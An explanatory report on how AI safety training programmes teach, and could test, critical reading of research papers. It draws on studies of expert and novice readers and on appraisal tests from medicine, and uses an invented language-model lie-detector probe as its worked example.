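# Teaching critical paper reading in AI safety training programmes and research groups

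## What critical reading is, and which programmes teach it to safety researchers

Critical reading, or critical appraisal, means judging whether the evidence in a research paper supports its claims, and how much that matters. It differs from comprehension, since a student can explain every step of a method and still have no view on whether the result is true. The reader produces a written or spoken critique that sets out the paper's claims, strengths and flaws, and how serious each flaw is.

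Medicine and science education have long taught critical reading as a separate skill, and most of the controlled evidence on how to teach it comes from those fields. AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, has a growing number of training programmes. Their participants need this skill almost as soon as they start, but most of the programmes publish little about how they teach it.

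### The component tasks

Critical reading consists of five tasks, and a reader can be good at one and poor at another. The following example uses an invented result to illustrate them.

Suppose a team sets out to build a lie detector for language models. The researchers tell a chatbot to answer factual questions honestly in half of the trials and dishonestly in the other half. They then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers inside the model as its input, to tell the two kinds of answer apart. On 200 fresh answers the probe is right 94% of the time, and the authors conclude that probes can detect lying in language models. The reader then has to:

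1. State the central claim, in a sentence that could turn out to be false. Here it is that a probe can tell when a language model is lying.
2. Trace the claim to its evidence. Everything rests on one number, 94% on 200 answers, and all of those answers come from a single chatbot with an explicit instruction to lie or to be honest.
3. Find rival explanations. The instruction sits in the chatbot's input the whole time, so the probe may have learned to spot the instruction and may know nothing about lying.
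4. Rank the flaws by severity. The instruction problem could sink the claim. The use of one chatbot only narrows it. The authors also give no margin of error, which hardly matters, since with 200 answers chance would move the figure by about three points either way. A critique that gives these three flaws equal weight has skipped the hard part.
5. Decide what to believe and what to do. A fair verdict is that the probe separates two experimental conditions and that nobody has yet shown it to detect lies. A test on lies that no one asked for, say when the chatbot bluffs in a game, would change that verdict in one direction or the other. A trainee who wants to spend three months building on the probe should run that test first.

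Neel Nanda, in *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), advises authors to reduce a paper to one to three key claims, with the evidence for them and a reason to care. Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. He wrote the advice for people drafting papers, but readers can also use it as a first check, since someone who has listed nine claims has probably not found the central one. He wants researchers to list flaws in their own results and alternative hypotheses, then turn them into experiments, and he warns that feeling convinced of a result is very different from its being true. He also recommends taking apart the experiments in papers one admires to see why they worked, which is worth copying in any class where "critique" has come to mean fault-finding.

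Readers can also check a result by reproducing or replicating it. Reproduction means running a paper's existing code or data again to see whether the reported results appear. Replication means implementing the method afresh, without the authors' code, for the same purpose. (Some fields swap the two terms.) With the invented lie detector, a reproduction would expose a mistyped 94%, and a replication would show whether the figure depends on a detail of the code that the authors left out of the paper. Both could succeed even if the rival explanation were true, because both would keep the instruction to lie. A reader would need to have thought of the rival explanation to know to change the experiment.

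### Why safety researchers need it early

In many sciences, readers can rely somewhat on peer review, the check by outside experts before a journal or conference accepts a paper. Safety researchers often can't, because much of their literature consists of preprints (papers posted online before review), technical reports from companies and other research organisations, and posts on sites such as the Alignment Forum. In *An Alignment Journal*, a post on the features and policies of a planned journal for the field, the journal's founders call the feedback on such work extremely uneven and say that deep expert review is often missing for all but the most popular pieces, though they have a journal to promote. Their first announcement, also titled *An Alignment Journal*, proposes to fill the gap with paid reviewers who sign their reviews and write a summary of each paper.

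According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, machine-learning researchers have largely abandoned journals for preprint servers, and safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to spend time writing formal papers at all. Nanda tells newcomers that many papers are "highly misleading/outright false". He does not think peer review settles whether a paper is reliable, because the big machine-learning conferences have a reasonably high bar but are also noisy in what they accept.

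Newcomers meet this mixture in their courses. *AI Interpretability*, a course on the meaning, methods and limits of the subject, assigns a 2020 article on circuits inside neural networks, two forum essays by Nanda, and a paper from NeurIPS, a large conference, in successive weeks. Outside experts will have checked these readings to very different degrees, and some are arguments about what the field should do and contain no experiments.

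Critical reading also includes judging whether a result still matters, because a reader could appraise every experiment in a paper correctly and still choose a poor project by building on it. Nanda describes fads in interpretability, in which a line of work is popular for a year or so, then runs into its limits and loses the field's interest. People who are catching up on the literature keep extending it. His most recent example is small refinements to sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into simpler parts, and he includes papers of his own in the fad.

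In the Anthropic stream of MATS, a mentored research fellowship, trainees get about a week to try out projects before they submit their preferences, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme description. LASR Labs, a London programme in which small teams each write a paper, also allows one week. How a trainee judges a few recent papers in that week can determine what they work on for the next two or three months.

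Part of Nanda's answer is to limit the time lost to bad choices. He suggests starting with throwaway projects of one to five days, then moving on to sprints of a week or two, and dropping the project after each sprint by default unless it looks truly promising. This helps less when a trainee's sprint builds on a false result and goes well, because good progress would persuade them to continue.

### Where trainees read papers in 2026

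MATS began in late 2021 and counted more than 500 alumni by January 2026. It moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. Each fellow works on a research project under an experienced researcher. Pivotal runs a smaller fellowship in London with the same format.

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a coding bootcamp. In 2025, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) taught much of ARENA's material on Saturdays in Australia, for people who could not leave a job or a degree. BlueDot Impact runs free online courses and says it has trained over 10,000 people since 2022. *AGI Strategy* is its general introduction, and *Technical AI Safety* is for people with some technical background.

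| Programme | Length and place | Who attends |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 weeks full-time, Berkeley and London, September to December 2026 | Adults of any background, in seven tracks from empirical research to biosecurity; prior safety experience not required |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks full-time, London, July to October 2026 | People with machine-learning engineering experience and strong quantitative skills, in teams of three or four |
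| Pivotal | 9 weeks, London, June to August 2026 | About 25 fellows, each with an outside mentor |
| ARENA | 4 to 5 weeks, London, October to November 2026 | About 30 people who code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability |
| TARA | 14 weeks part-time, Sydney and Melbourne, March to May 2025 | 21 professionals and students, of whom 19 finished |
| BlueDot Impact, *Technical AI Safety* | 30 hours over 6 days or 6 weeks, online | Researchers, engineers and early-career people who know roughly how language models learn |
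| BlueDot Impact, *AGI Strategy* | 25 hours over 5 days or 5 weeks, online | Professionals changing field, people heading for safety or governance roles, and newcomers |

Participants in these programmes vary more in background than the entry requirements suggest. The 29 participants in ARENA's January and February 2026 bootcamp included seven current or recent doctoral students, seven software engineers, six undergraduate or master's students and three people already working in safety research. Some will have written conference reviews, and others may never have read a machine-learning paper to the end. An appraisal exercise that suits one of these groups will probably bore or lose the other.

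LASR Labs comes closest to teaching appraisal openly. In the opening week, called week 0, participants learn about and "critically evaluate" a handful of technical safety projects with help from staff, then state which they would like to join. LASR Labs says that working out which projects are promising is difficult, often takes people many years to learn, and is essential to useful work. Participants evaluate proposed projects and how those projects would be useful, so the exercise is more certain to give practice in the last of the five tasks than in tracing claims to evidence. LASR's call for applicants doesn't describe the procedure, so a programme that wanted to copy week 0 would have to ask LASR for the details.

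MATS's 2026 programme descriptions include nothing about how fellows learn to read papers. They list workshops on parts of the research process and seminars on safety topics, but MATS otherwise leaves training to the mentor, whom each fellow meets for at least an hour a week. According to the MATS report on winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda's 30 trainees had reading groups on four interpretability papers during a month-long online phase, including *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*. The official workshops that MATS named for the whole cohort covered conference preparation, making research ideas concrete, theories of change, burnout and testing language models, but not reading. By the 2025–26 round, participants in Nanda's stream could choose whether to read papers, attend talks or try small projects during three part-time weeks of preparation, according to *Neel Nanda MATS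 Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*.

MATS values something close to critical reading, which it calls "taste" and has defined as good judgement about the direction of research, including which hypotheses to consider and which assumptions to test. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, applicants to its empirical track take standardised assessments of research taste and technical implementation. MATS does not explain on its application page whether the taste assessment involves judging a paper. If it does, MATS tests applicants for critical reading but has no published method for teaching it to those it admits.

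On most days ARENA assigns a short selection of readings, which it says are meant to inform the coding exercises. In the last week participants choose a paper and try to replicate its results. Replication can teach them a good deal about the paper, but ARENA describes no exercise in which participants write or present a critique, and neither does TARA in its account of the Australian version.

BlueDot Impact's participants do two to three hours of reading and writing before each two-hour discussion. BlueDot promises a working understanding of the main problems and approaches in technical safety, and a facilitator who will challenge participants' assumptions. A good facilitator could spend much of the discussion on whether the evidence in a reading supports its claims, but the course description neither requires this nor rules it out. The same applies when university societies run the courses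 locally, which BlueDot Impact (2026) allows, with the readings beforehand and a weekly discussion.

Reading groups outside the programmes are where people spend whole sessions on papers. Inversion Lab for AI Safety's *AI Safety Readings* usually meets on Mondays at 14:00 Copenhagen time, is open to people of any background, and assigns a named presenter to each recent paper. Research teams do much the same for their own members. Members of MIT's LINGO Lab, which is not specifically a safety team, vote on a theme for their *Reading Group* and then spend a few weeks on related papers and textbook chapters, sometimes with an invited speaker. Both groups post schedules that show who led the discussion of each paper, but not whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

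The omission of critical reading may be deliberate. Nanda says academic types often make the mistake of reading for months before they write any code, and advises newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics and learn the rest by doing research. On that view, a separate class in appraising papers would only delay research, and trainees will learn to doubt other people's results once they have been wrong about a few of their own. This is a plausible claim about how people learn, but it needs testing.

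### Terms for reading the evidence

ARENA and MATS both ask participants to rate their own progress. These ratings show how people feel about a course, but not whether the course or something else in those weeks caused their progress. People who join a journal club, a recurring meeting to discuss papers everyone has read, are also likely to be keener than those who don't, and keen people improve even without a club.

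A randomised trial deals with this by assigning learners by chance either to the practice under test or to a control group, which is used for comparison. With enough learners, chance spreads keenness and prior skill about evenly over the two groups, so if one group later scores clearly higher, the practice is the likely reason. To show that a journal club itself helped, its members would have to outscore a control group that spent the same hours reading alone, because outscoring people who did nothing would show only that the hours helped.

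Trials use different tests and scales, so researchers often convert their results into a standardised difference, which is the gap between the two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. For example, if readers are tested on finding errors planted in a paper, and the trained group finds 12 on average, the control group finds 10, and individual scores typically lie about 4 from their group's average, the standardised difference is (12 − 10) / 4 = 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. At 0.5, the average trained reader does better than roughly 69% of the control group, if scores follow a bell curve.

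The standardised difference depends on the spread of scores as much as on the gap. If the same two extra errors had come from a class of very similar students, with a spread of 2, the standardised difference would have been 1.0 for the same amount of learning. Safety programmes with strict entry tests may well have classes like that, so a programme director who compares their result with one from a mixed class of medical students should look at the raw scores too.

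## How experienced scientists read papers, and how novices differ

To find out what good readers do, researchers have interviewed, surveyed and watched physicists, biologists, mathematicians, historians and fact-checkers. None of these studies observed machine-learning researchers. The closest in subject is *How Do We Read Formal Claims?*, an eye-tracking study of 34 students with different levels of preparation who worked on proofs about algorithms. A safety programme therefore has to base its idea of an expert reader on other fields, and some expert habits will transfer better than others.

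### Choosing what to read and when to stop

Charles Bazerman (1985), in *Physicists Reading Physics*, interviewed seven research physicists, most of them for 90 to 120 minutes, and watched four of them search for or read articles. They read to advance their own research, and this purpose shaped nearly everything about how they read. When scanning a table of contents, they noticed titles with familiar words or names, but looked further into only about a quarter of these. They seldom read an article from start to finish. Theorists often skipped the methods of an experimental paper and went straight to the results. Readers often glanced at the introduction, the conclusions and perhaps the figures, then filed the article for later.

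One theorist was considering a mathematical technique for his own work. He spent five minutes on the paper's equations and table of results, and saw that the technique needed fifteen terms to become accurate, when he would have liked five. But he respected the authors, who called the method "practical and numerically stable" in their conclusion, so he went back to the beginning and read for another half hour. He noticed that they gave no reason for a central choice, that the method needed more computing power than he had, and that the worked examples were too simple. He decided that "practical and numerically stable" was rather faint praise and dropped the paper without a third reading, in which he would have worked through the equations himself.

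The physicist put more effort into each reading than the one before, and he went on only when he had found a reason to. Three-pass reading makes a routine of much the same idea. But he could stop early because he knew how many terms a good method takes and how hard the real problems were. Another of the physicists ignored any article with "divalent cations" in its title, because experiments in his own lab and a large number of inconclusive papers had convinced him that the approach was unproductive. Nanda draws on the same sort of experience when he dismisses small refinements to sparse autoencoders. A newcomer who discarded papers that quickly, without such experience, would mostly be guessing.

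Reading out of order isn't a reliable sign of expertise. In the survey reported in *How, and why, science and health researchers read scientific (IMRAD) papers*, 46% of established researchers and research managers said they read the text of the results fourth, its usual printed position after the abstract, introduction and methods. Only 29% of research students and 28% of mid-career researchers did the same. *A ChatGPT Assisted Reading Protocol for Undergraduate Research Students* summarises a study by Lennox and colleagues, which found that undergraduates favoured some sections over others and skimmed or skipped numerical data. A class on jumping around in a paper might therefore teach trainees to do something they already do badly.

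### Figures, methods and missing steps

Experienced readers seem to value different parts of a paper than novices do. Hubbard and Dunbar (2017), in *Perceptions of scientific research literature and strategies for reading papers*, surveyed 300 students and researchers in the biological sciences at the University of Cambridge, of whom 260 answered every question. Undergraduates ranked the abstract as the most important section for understanding a paper and the methods as the least important. Academics ranked the methods third, behind the figures and the text of the results.

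Ratings of difficulty followed a similar pattern. Only 29% of second-year and 24% of final-year undergraduates called the methods easy to read, but 81% of PhD students did, and the share hardly changed after that. PhD students use such methods every day, which could well explain the jump. But the survey compared different people at one time, so the jump could also arise because people who find methods sections easy are more likely to go on to a PhD. These are also all self-ratings, and someone who finds a methods section easy may still miss what is wrong with it.

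The finding about why students read may be more useful to a teacher. Of the second-year students, 28% said they read papers to evaluate the data critically, while 72% said they read them to find examples for exam answers. Among final-year students, 76% said they read to evaluate the data and 92% to find examples. Hubbard and Dunbar point out that Cambridge's exams rewarded such examples and left little room for detailed criticism, so the students may have been reading for their exams. A training programme can change the purpose with very little effort by asking participants to make a decision along with the reading. LASR Labs does this in week 0, when participants have to say which project they would join.

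In *Expert–Novice Comparison Reveals Pedagogical Implications for Students' Analysis of Primary Literature*, Nelms and Segura-Totten (2019) asked biology faculty and undergraduates to think aloud while reading a research article, which gives a closer view of reading than a survey can. Faculty summarised and took notes to keep the material manageable, and they analysed and evaluated the data more often than the students did. However, thinking aloud may change how people read, and could even improve their reading if it forces them to explain the text to themselves.

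Eye-tracking avoids most of this problem. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University. Each participant read six short arguments on a screen and judged whether each was a valid proof. The two groups did not differ reliably in how long they took. The students spent 55% of their reading time on the formulae, and the mathematicians spent 45%. Both groups spent about the same number of seconds on the formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, where most of the logic was. The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often than the students did, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines.

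Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for warrants. A warrant is the reason why one statement follows from another, and authors often leave it out. The researchers tested this on a nine-line proof with a false step in the middle, which claims that any number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. The number 9 is a counterexample because its only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3. Every mathematician rejected the proof, but only 55% of the students did. The mathematicians made on average 14.9 more back-and-forth checks at steps that needed a warrant than at steps that didn't, while for students the difference was 5.0. The proof has six steps that needed a warrant and only two that didn't, so some of the gap between the groups may come from mathematicians looking back more often everywhere. Still, both groups checked more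 where a warrant was missing, which suggests that the students had some idea of where to look but put less work into it.

Empirical papers also have missing warrants. In the invented lie-detector paper, the unstated assumption is that the probe wasn't simply picking up the instruction. A trainee could spend an hour on the 94% and the probe's mathematics without noticing the problem. The comparison is an analogy, since the mathematicians read proofs and had no experiments to judge, but tracing a claim to its evidence is similar enough that the approach is worth trying in class.

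### Leaving the page to check its source

Sometimes it is better to stop reading a source and look elsewhere. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. One task was to compare articles on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American College of Pediatricians. The Academy is the world's largest professional body for paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The College is a splinter group of perhaps 200 to 500 that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Half of the historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 60% of the students chose the College's.

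The fact-checkers did better by reading less of the College's page. On average they left it after 32 seconds and opened new browser tabs to find out what others had written about the organisation, a habit Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. Nine of the students never left the page. Most of the historians concentrated on the article, and seven of the ten mentioned its references as a sign that they could trust it. A second task used a website about the minimum wage that a public relations firm had set up. Every fact-checker traced the site to the firm, compared with six of the historians and 40% of the students.

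The fact-checkers did better than the historians, who judge documents for a living, even though most of the fact-checkers had only a bachelor's degree. Their method, lateral reading, required no knowledge of paediatrics or wage policy, so it seems like something a newcomer could learn quickly, although it does take some skill with a search engine. One historian tried it on the minimum-wage site, but because of how she typed the name, she got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating, and she gave up.

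An abstract, a list of references and a tidy layout reassured historians and students, and nearly every machine-learning preprint has all three. For a preprint, lateral reading could mean spending a few minutes finding out who funded the work, whether anyone has tried to replicate it, and what critics have written on the Alignment Forum or in public reviews. In the lie detector example, a trainee might find that another team had already tried the probe on lies no one had asked for. But the trainee would find nothing if nobody had yet thought of the problem with the instruction.

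The two tasks rewarded people for finding out who was behind a website, which is a narrower question than whether a paper's evidence supports its claims. Respectable groups publish wrong results. Wineburg and McGrew cite a study by Shanahan and colleagues in which mathematicians deliberately ignored a paper's author because the name would distract them. Bazerman's physicists cared a great deal about names, and one of them didn't always look closely at a paper's experimental section if he knew the people and their work. That shortcut will be tempting in AI safety, a field so small that trainees soon learn who the well-known researchers are. Even after searching for known problems with a paper, a trainee still has to judge the experiment.

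### Experts outside their own field

The seven physicists Bazerman studied generally took the articles they read to be reliable, because most were outside the areas they knew well. Experimentalists and theorists generally didn't question each other's papers. Only one physicist, a laboratory head with a broad knowledge of his field, was critical of most of what he read.

When the others did judge a paper, they drew on their own work. The experimentalists asked whether the authors had used the right techniques and followed the necessary protocols. One theorist concentrated on the simplifying assumptions, because he found that the calculations built on them were rarely wrong. Both biophysicists trusted a paper more if its authors admitted to experimental difficulties, particularly ones the biophysicists had run into themselves. A trainee can learn to look for such admissions, but won't know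 which difficulties the authors should have mentioned.

An academic in the Cambridge survey also noted, unprompted, that their answers assumed a familiar field and that almost the reverse would be true of a paper from outside it. The difference probably comes partly from how experts organise what they know. In *A card-sorting tool to measure expert versus novice thinking in scientific research*, faculty and postdoctoral researchers were more likely than students to sort cards about research by their deeper features.

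This matters for safety programmes because many of their participants are changing fields. A physicist with a doctorate who joins MATS may read interpretability papers about as trustingly as an undergraduate would. Programmes that select for research experience shouldn't assume that it has taught people to appraise papers in a new field. The evidence also favours spending several weeks on one theme, as the LINGO Lab reading group does, over changing topic at every meeting, which makes the group outsiders each time. By the fourth paper on probes, the group will have some idea of what a normal result looks like and which controls other authors used.

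### Which habits a programme can teach

Good researchers may not know how they read, which makes it risky to base teaching on their own accounts. Mathematicians have told interviewers that they first skim a proof for its overall structure and then go back for the details. Inglis and Alcock checked this by measuring how long each reader took to first look at a proof's last line. Someone who skimmed would get there early, but the mathematicians took 50% of their total reading time on average, and the students 66%. One mathematician said afterwards that she would normally scan a proof before reading it line by line, but the recording of her eye movements showed that she hadn't.

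Later studies count against two of the other explanations for the mismatch. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, tracked mathematicians' eyes as they read entire research papers and again found no evidence of skimming. This makes it less likely that the earlier proofs were simply too short to need it. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, instructed readers both to understand proofs and to check them, and found negligible differences in how they read. This makes it less likely that the mismatch arose because the mathematicians had described how they read to understand a proof rather than to check one.

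Bazerman, however, saw no obvious gap between what his physicists said about their reading and what they did. He looked at larger choices, such as which articles they opened and which sections they skipped. People can notice themselves making those choices, but they are much less likely to notice where their eyes go from one second to the next. A mentor's account of why they gave up on a paper is therefore probably more useful to a trainee than their theory of how they read.

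Experts also give conflicting advice. Hubbard and Dunbar asked researchers for a single tip for someone reading their first paper, and 88 replied. Sixty recommended reading selectively, but they didn't agree on an order, and three said to ignore the methods section, which academics in the same survey had ranked third in importance. Thirty said to read critically, which a newcomer may not know how to do.

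Experts don't always agree on the verdict either. The 12 mathematicians split evenly over one of the six proofs, and five of them rejected another that earlier researchers had presented as a genuine proof. Some of their objections were about style, but others were mathematical. A facilitator who treats one expert's critique as the answer key may mark down a trainee who has made a reasonable judgement. Planted-flaw tests reduce this problem because the testers know which errors they put in.

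Even when experts do have a particular reading habit, researchers still need to show that novices benefit from adopting it. Inglis and Alcock describe one case with such evidence. Chi and colleagues noticed that students who learned more from physics texts explained the material to themselves as they read and supplied connections that the text left out. They then asked school students to do this with a biology text, and those students learned significantly more than others who read it twice. In a later study by Ainsworth and Burcham, short training materials on self-explanation raised comprehension test scores by 30%. In 2014, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis applied the idea to mathematical proofs, and their training improved students' attention to logical relationships and their comprehension.

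Looking for missing warrants therefore most deserves a place in the curriculum. A teacher can ask trainees to stop at each important step in a paper's argument, decide whether it needs a justification, write down what that justification would have to be, and judge whether it holds. The results so far are about understanding, so it is only a reasonable guess that the exercise also helps people reject bad empirical papers.

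Lateral reading is the next skill to teach, because it needs little background knowledge and takes minutes to demonstrate. However, Wineburg and McGrew's comparison shows only that fact-checkers do it, and does not test a way of teaching it. Teachers can also have trainees read the figures and methods before the discussion section, and ask for a verdict on every paper. No study here shows that either practice improves judgement, but both take very little effort.

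Researchers seem to learn to reject papers quickly, judge which flaws are serious, and sense where their field is heading by working in it. Hubbard and Dunbar think it unrealistic to expect students to read as professional researchers do, and recommend introducing the background in a more accessible form before a highly technical paper. They also suggest that CREATE, a teaching method in which students analyse a paper's data and propose the next experiment, may give students some of the research context they lack. *Postsecondary biology students' ways of participating in the critique and discussion of primary scientific literature* warns against teaching critique as a fixed set of rules, because what is worth criticising depends on the paper and the reader's purpose. For the first few weeks, trainees should probably read fewer papers than their mentors do, more slowly and on a single topic,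 with someone available to tell them which of their objections matter.

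## Testing whether someone can appraise a paper

People are poor judges of their own ability to appraise a paper, so asking trainees how well they can do it is the easiest test but not a reliable one. Lai and Teng (2011), in *Self-perceived competence correlates poorly with objectively measured competence in Evidence Based Medicine*, compared self-ratings with test scores for 45 medical students in Malaysia. The students were near the end of six months of training in evidence-based medicine, which means using research findings to decide how to treat patients. On average, they rated their appraisal skills at 78% of the maximum but scored 49% on the matching part of a written test.

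Those two percentages aren't quite comparable, because a student who ticked the lowest answer to every question would apparently still have a self-rating of about 25%. The correlation between ratings and scores avoids this problem, and it was only 0.24 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). With 45 students, the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 0.5, but even 0.5 would make a self-rating a poor guide to any one person's skill.

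The wording of the question also matters a great deal. Almost all of the students (95%) felt confident about appraising at least some types of study, but none said they could "often" tell a good study from a not-so-good one, which is roughly what appraisal means.

Self-ratings can also make a course look more effective than it was. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* (Wong, Strowd and colleagues, 2017), junior neurologists reviewed papers for practice, and half were randomly assigned to discuss their reviews with a mentor. The mentored group agreed more strongly that the exercise had improved their understanding of research methods (3.7 against 2.6 out of 5), but the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups in tested knowledge or review quality. In a trial of reviewer training at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, 81% of those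 who attended a workshop expected to write better reviews, but the actual gains were slight.

Credentials may not be a good substitute for testing. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their reviews. Most background factors, including academic rank and formal training in critical appraisal or statistics, did not predict higher ratings. Some older research found that people with long training in statistics and epidemiology reviewed better, so the question remains open.

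### Written tests from medicine

Medical schools have been testing appraisal for over twenty years. *A systematic review and taxonomy of tools for evaluating evidence-based medicine teaching* (Kumaravel, Hearn and colleagues, 2020) found twelve tests with published evidence on how well they work. All twelve cover appraisal, and eight also cover other skills, such as searching for studies. Three of the best known are the Fresno test, the Berlin Questionnaire and the ACE (Assessing Competency in Evidence Based Medicine) tool.

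The table gives each test's internal consistency, which measures, from 0 to 1, how similarly the test's questions rank people. Test developers usually want at least 0.7.

| Test | What candidates do | Internal consistency | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresno | Answer 12 questions, seven of them open-ended and about patient scenarios, and five that are calculations or fill-in-the-blank | 0.88 | Novices 96, experts 148, out of 212 |
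| Berlin | Answer 15 multiple-choice questions with five options each | 0.75 and 0.82 for its two versions | Untrained students 4.2, course participants 6.3, experts 11.9, out of 15 |
| ACE | Read a patient scenario, a search strategy and an extract from a made-up article, then answer 15 yes/no questions | 0.69 | Novices 8.6, intermediate students 9.5, advanced students 10.4, out of 15 |

The Fresno test takes candidates 30 to 60 minutes, and someone then has to mark it with a detailed scoring guide. Markers in the original study agreed well, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.98 on individual questions. Lai and Teng, who used an adapted version, agreed just as well on total scores (0.90), but their correlation on one question was only 0.52. The open-ended questions show whether candidates know what to look for in a study, but candidates only have to describe what would make a study valid in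 general, not find what is wrong with a particular one.

The Berlin Questionnaire is quicker to take and needs no judgement to mark. It has two equivalent versions, so a teacher can give one before a course and the other after, and students can't improve just by remembering the questions. Ilic, Nordin and colleagues (2014) say in *Development and validation of the ACE tool* that it focuses heavily on calculating and interpreting statistics. A trainee could do well on it and still miss a rival explanation for a paper's results.

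Ilic and colleagues designed the ACE tool to cover more of the process in less time, and their 342 students took about 13 minutes on average. But guessing on every yes/no question would give an average score of 7.5, and the novices averaged only 8.6. Seven of the questions concern appraisal, and results on three of these barely correlated with results on the rest of the test. On one of the three, 15% of novices, 97% of intermediate students and 19% of advanced students answered correctly. Ilic and colleagues suggest that uneven results like these came from what the students had been learning that year, but a swing that large looks more like a fault in the question.

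The same people can be rated differently depending on which test they take. Buljan, Jerončić and colleagues (2018), in *How to choose an evidence-based medicine knowledge test for medical students?*, gave all three tests to a class of 39 Croatian students before and after a one-week course. After the course, the typical student scored 73% on the ACE tool, 60% on the Berlin Questionnaire and 45% on the Fresno test. By the researchers' grading, the ACE score is "good" and the Fresno score is a fail or close to one.

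Guessing could explain most of this gap. Someone who guessed every answer would be expected to score 50% on the ACE tool, 20% on the Berlin Questionnaire and close to zero on the Fresno test. If we subtract those marks and rescale, the three scores are nearly equal, at 46%, 50% and 45%. This assumes that students who didn't know an answer guessed blindly, which won't be quite true. The tests still differed in how much improvement they measured. Scores rose by 31 percentage points on the Fresno test and by 13 on each of the others. The same correction raises those smaller gains to about 26 points on the ACE tool and 16 on the Berlin Questionnaire. Anyone who compares courses by their gains therefore needs to check that the courses used the same test.

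The MacRae examination is less famous but closer to what a safety programme needs. It was developed with 44 surgical trainees in Toronto. Candidates read three articles, answer short questions about each, and rate the quality of the study on 7-point scales. Kumaravel and colleagues report an internal consistency of 0.77. Agreement between two markers was 0.91 when one was a specialist in clinical research methods and the other was not, and 0.78 when the specialist was paired with a nurse.

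The Test of Scientific Literacy Skills has 28 multiple-choice questions for undergraduates on introductory biology courses. It covers skills such as reading graphs, understanding basic statistics and judging whether a source is trustworthy. Most people who get into a technical safety programme would probably score near the top, so the test could measure little of their progress.

None of these tests would work unchanged for machine learning. Many of the questions are about clinical trials, diagnostic tests and the treatment of individual patients, and someone would have to replace them with questions about baselines, data leakage and choices made after seeing the results. The format of the MacRae examination would carry over easily, but the reliability statistics wouldn't, because they apply only to the original questions and the people who answered them.

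### Papers with planted flaws

In a planted-flaw test, testers insert errors into a paper and score readers on how many they find. Researchers first used such tests on peer reviewers, who did badly. The review *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper. Reviewers found two on average, and none found more than five.

The largest study of this kind, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), gave similar results. It analysed reviews by 607 *BMJ* reviewers, who each received the same three papers over several months. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%.

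Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigned patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper had spotted it, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't. Finding the flaw was therefore somewhat linked to reaching the right verdict, although a sizeable minority of those who rejected a paper didn't mention it.

These figures probably understate what the reviewers could have found. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the first report on the same trial, notes that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn the paper. The reviewers were also unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study. Some discovered through a literature search that the papers were altered versions of published articles, and then either trusted them more or looked harder for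 errors.

A teacher can get round part of this by asking readers for every flaw they can find. *FLAWS* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for finding errors in scientific papers, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to identify flaws when asked to review a paper, but did better when asked specifically to look for errors. People may well respond in the same way. If they do, a trainee who misses a flaw in an ordinary review may still be able to recognise it.

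Planted-flaw tests are attractive partly because markers seldom disagree about the score. When two people counted the major errors that each *BMJ* reviewer had reported, their agreement was 0.91, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 when two editors rated the overall quality of the same reviews.

The weakness is that testers plant the errors that are easy to plant. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests language models on altered papers, covers only errors with a definite location, such as a wrong number, a faulty derivation or a citation that doesn't support its sentence. It leaves out missing controls, inadequate experiments and questions of significance, because these are harder to measure and often have no clear right answer. But the main flaw in the invented lie-detector paper is of that kind. Even if every number in it were correct, the reader would still have to notice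 that the authors never tested the probe on lies that nobody had asked for.

Omissions also seem harder to find than other flaws. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. The study had no human readers, so it is only suggestive, but a test for trainees should include several omissions and report the results on them separately.

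### Scoring a critique

Suppose testers plant eight flaws in a paper, and a reader called Ana lists 12 criticisms. Five match planted flaws, four are valid but concern problems the testers didn't plant, and three are wrong.

Ana's hit rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. Of her 12 criticisms, 9 (75%) are valid: 5 identify planted flaws and 4 identify other real problems. A marker who counted only the planted flaws as correct would get 5/12, or 42%, and would penalise Ana for noticing real problems that the testers had overlooked. So somebody who knows the subject has to check every criticism that doesn't match a planted flaw, which takes up most of the marking time.

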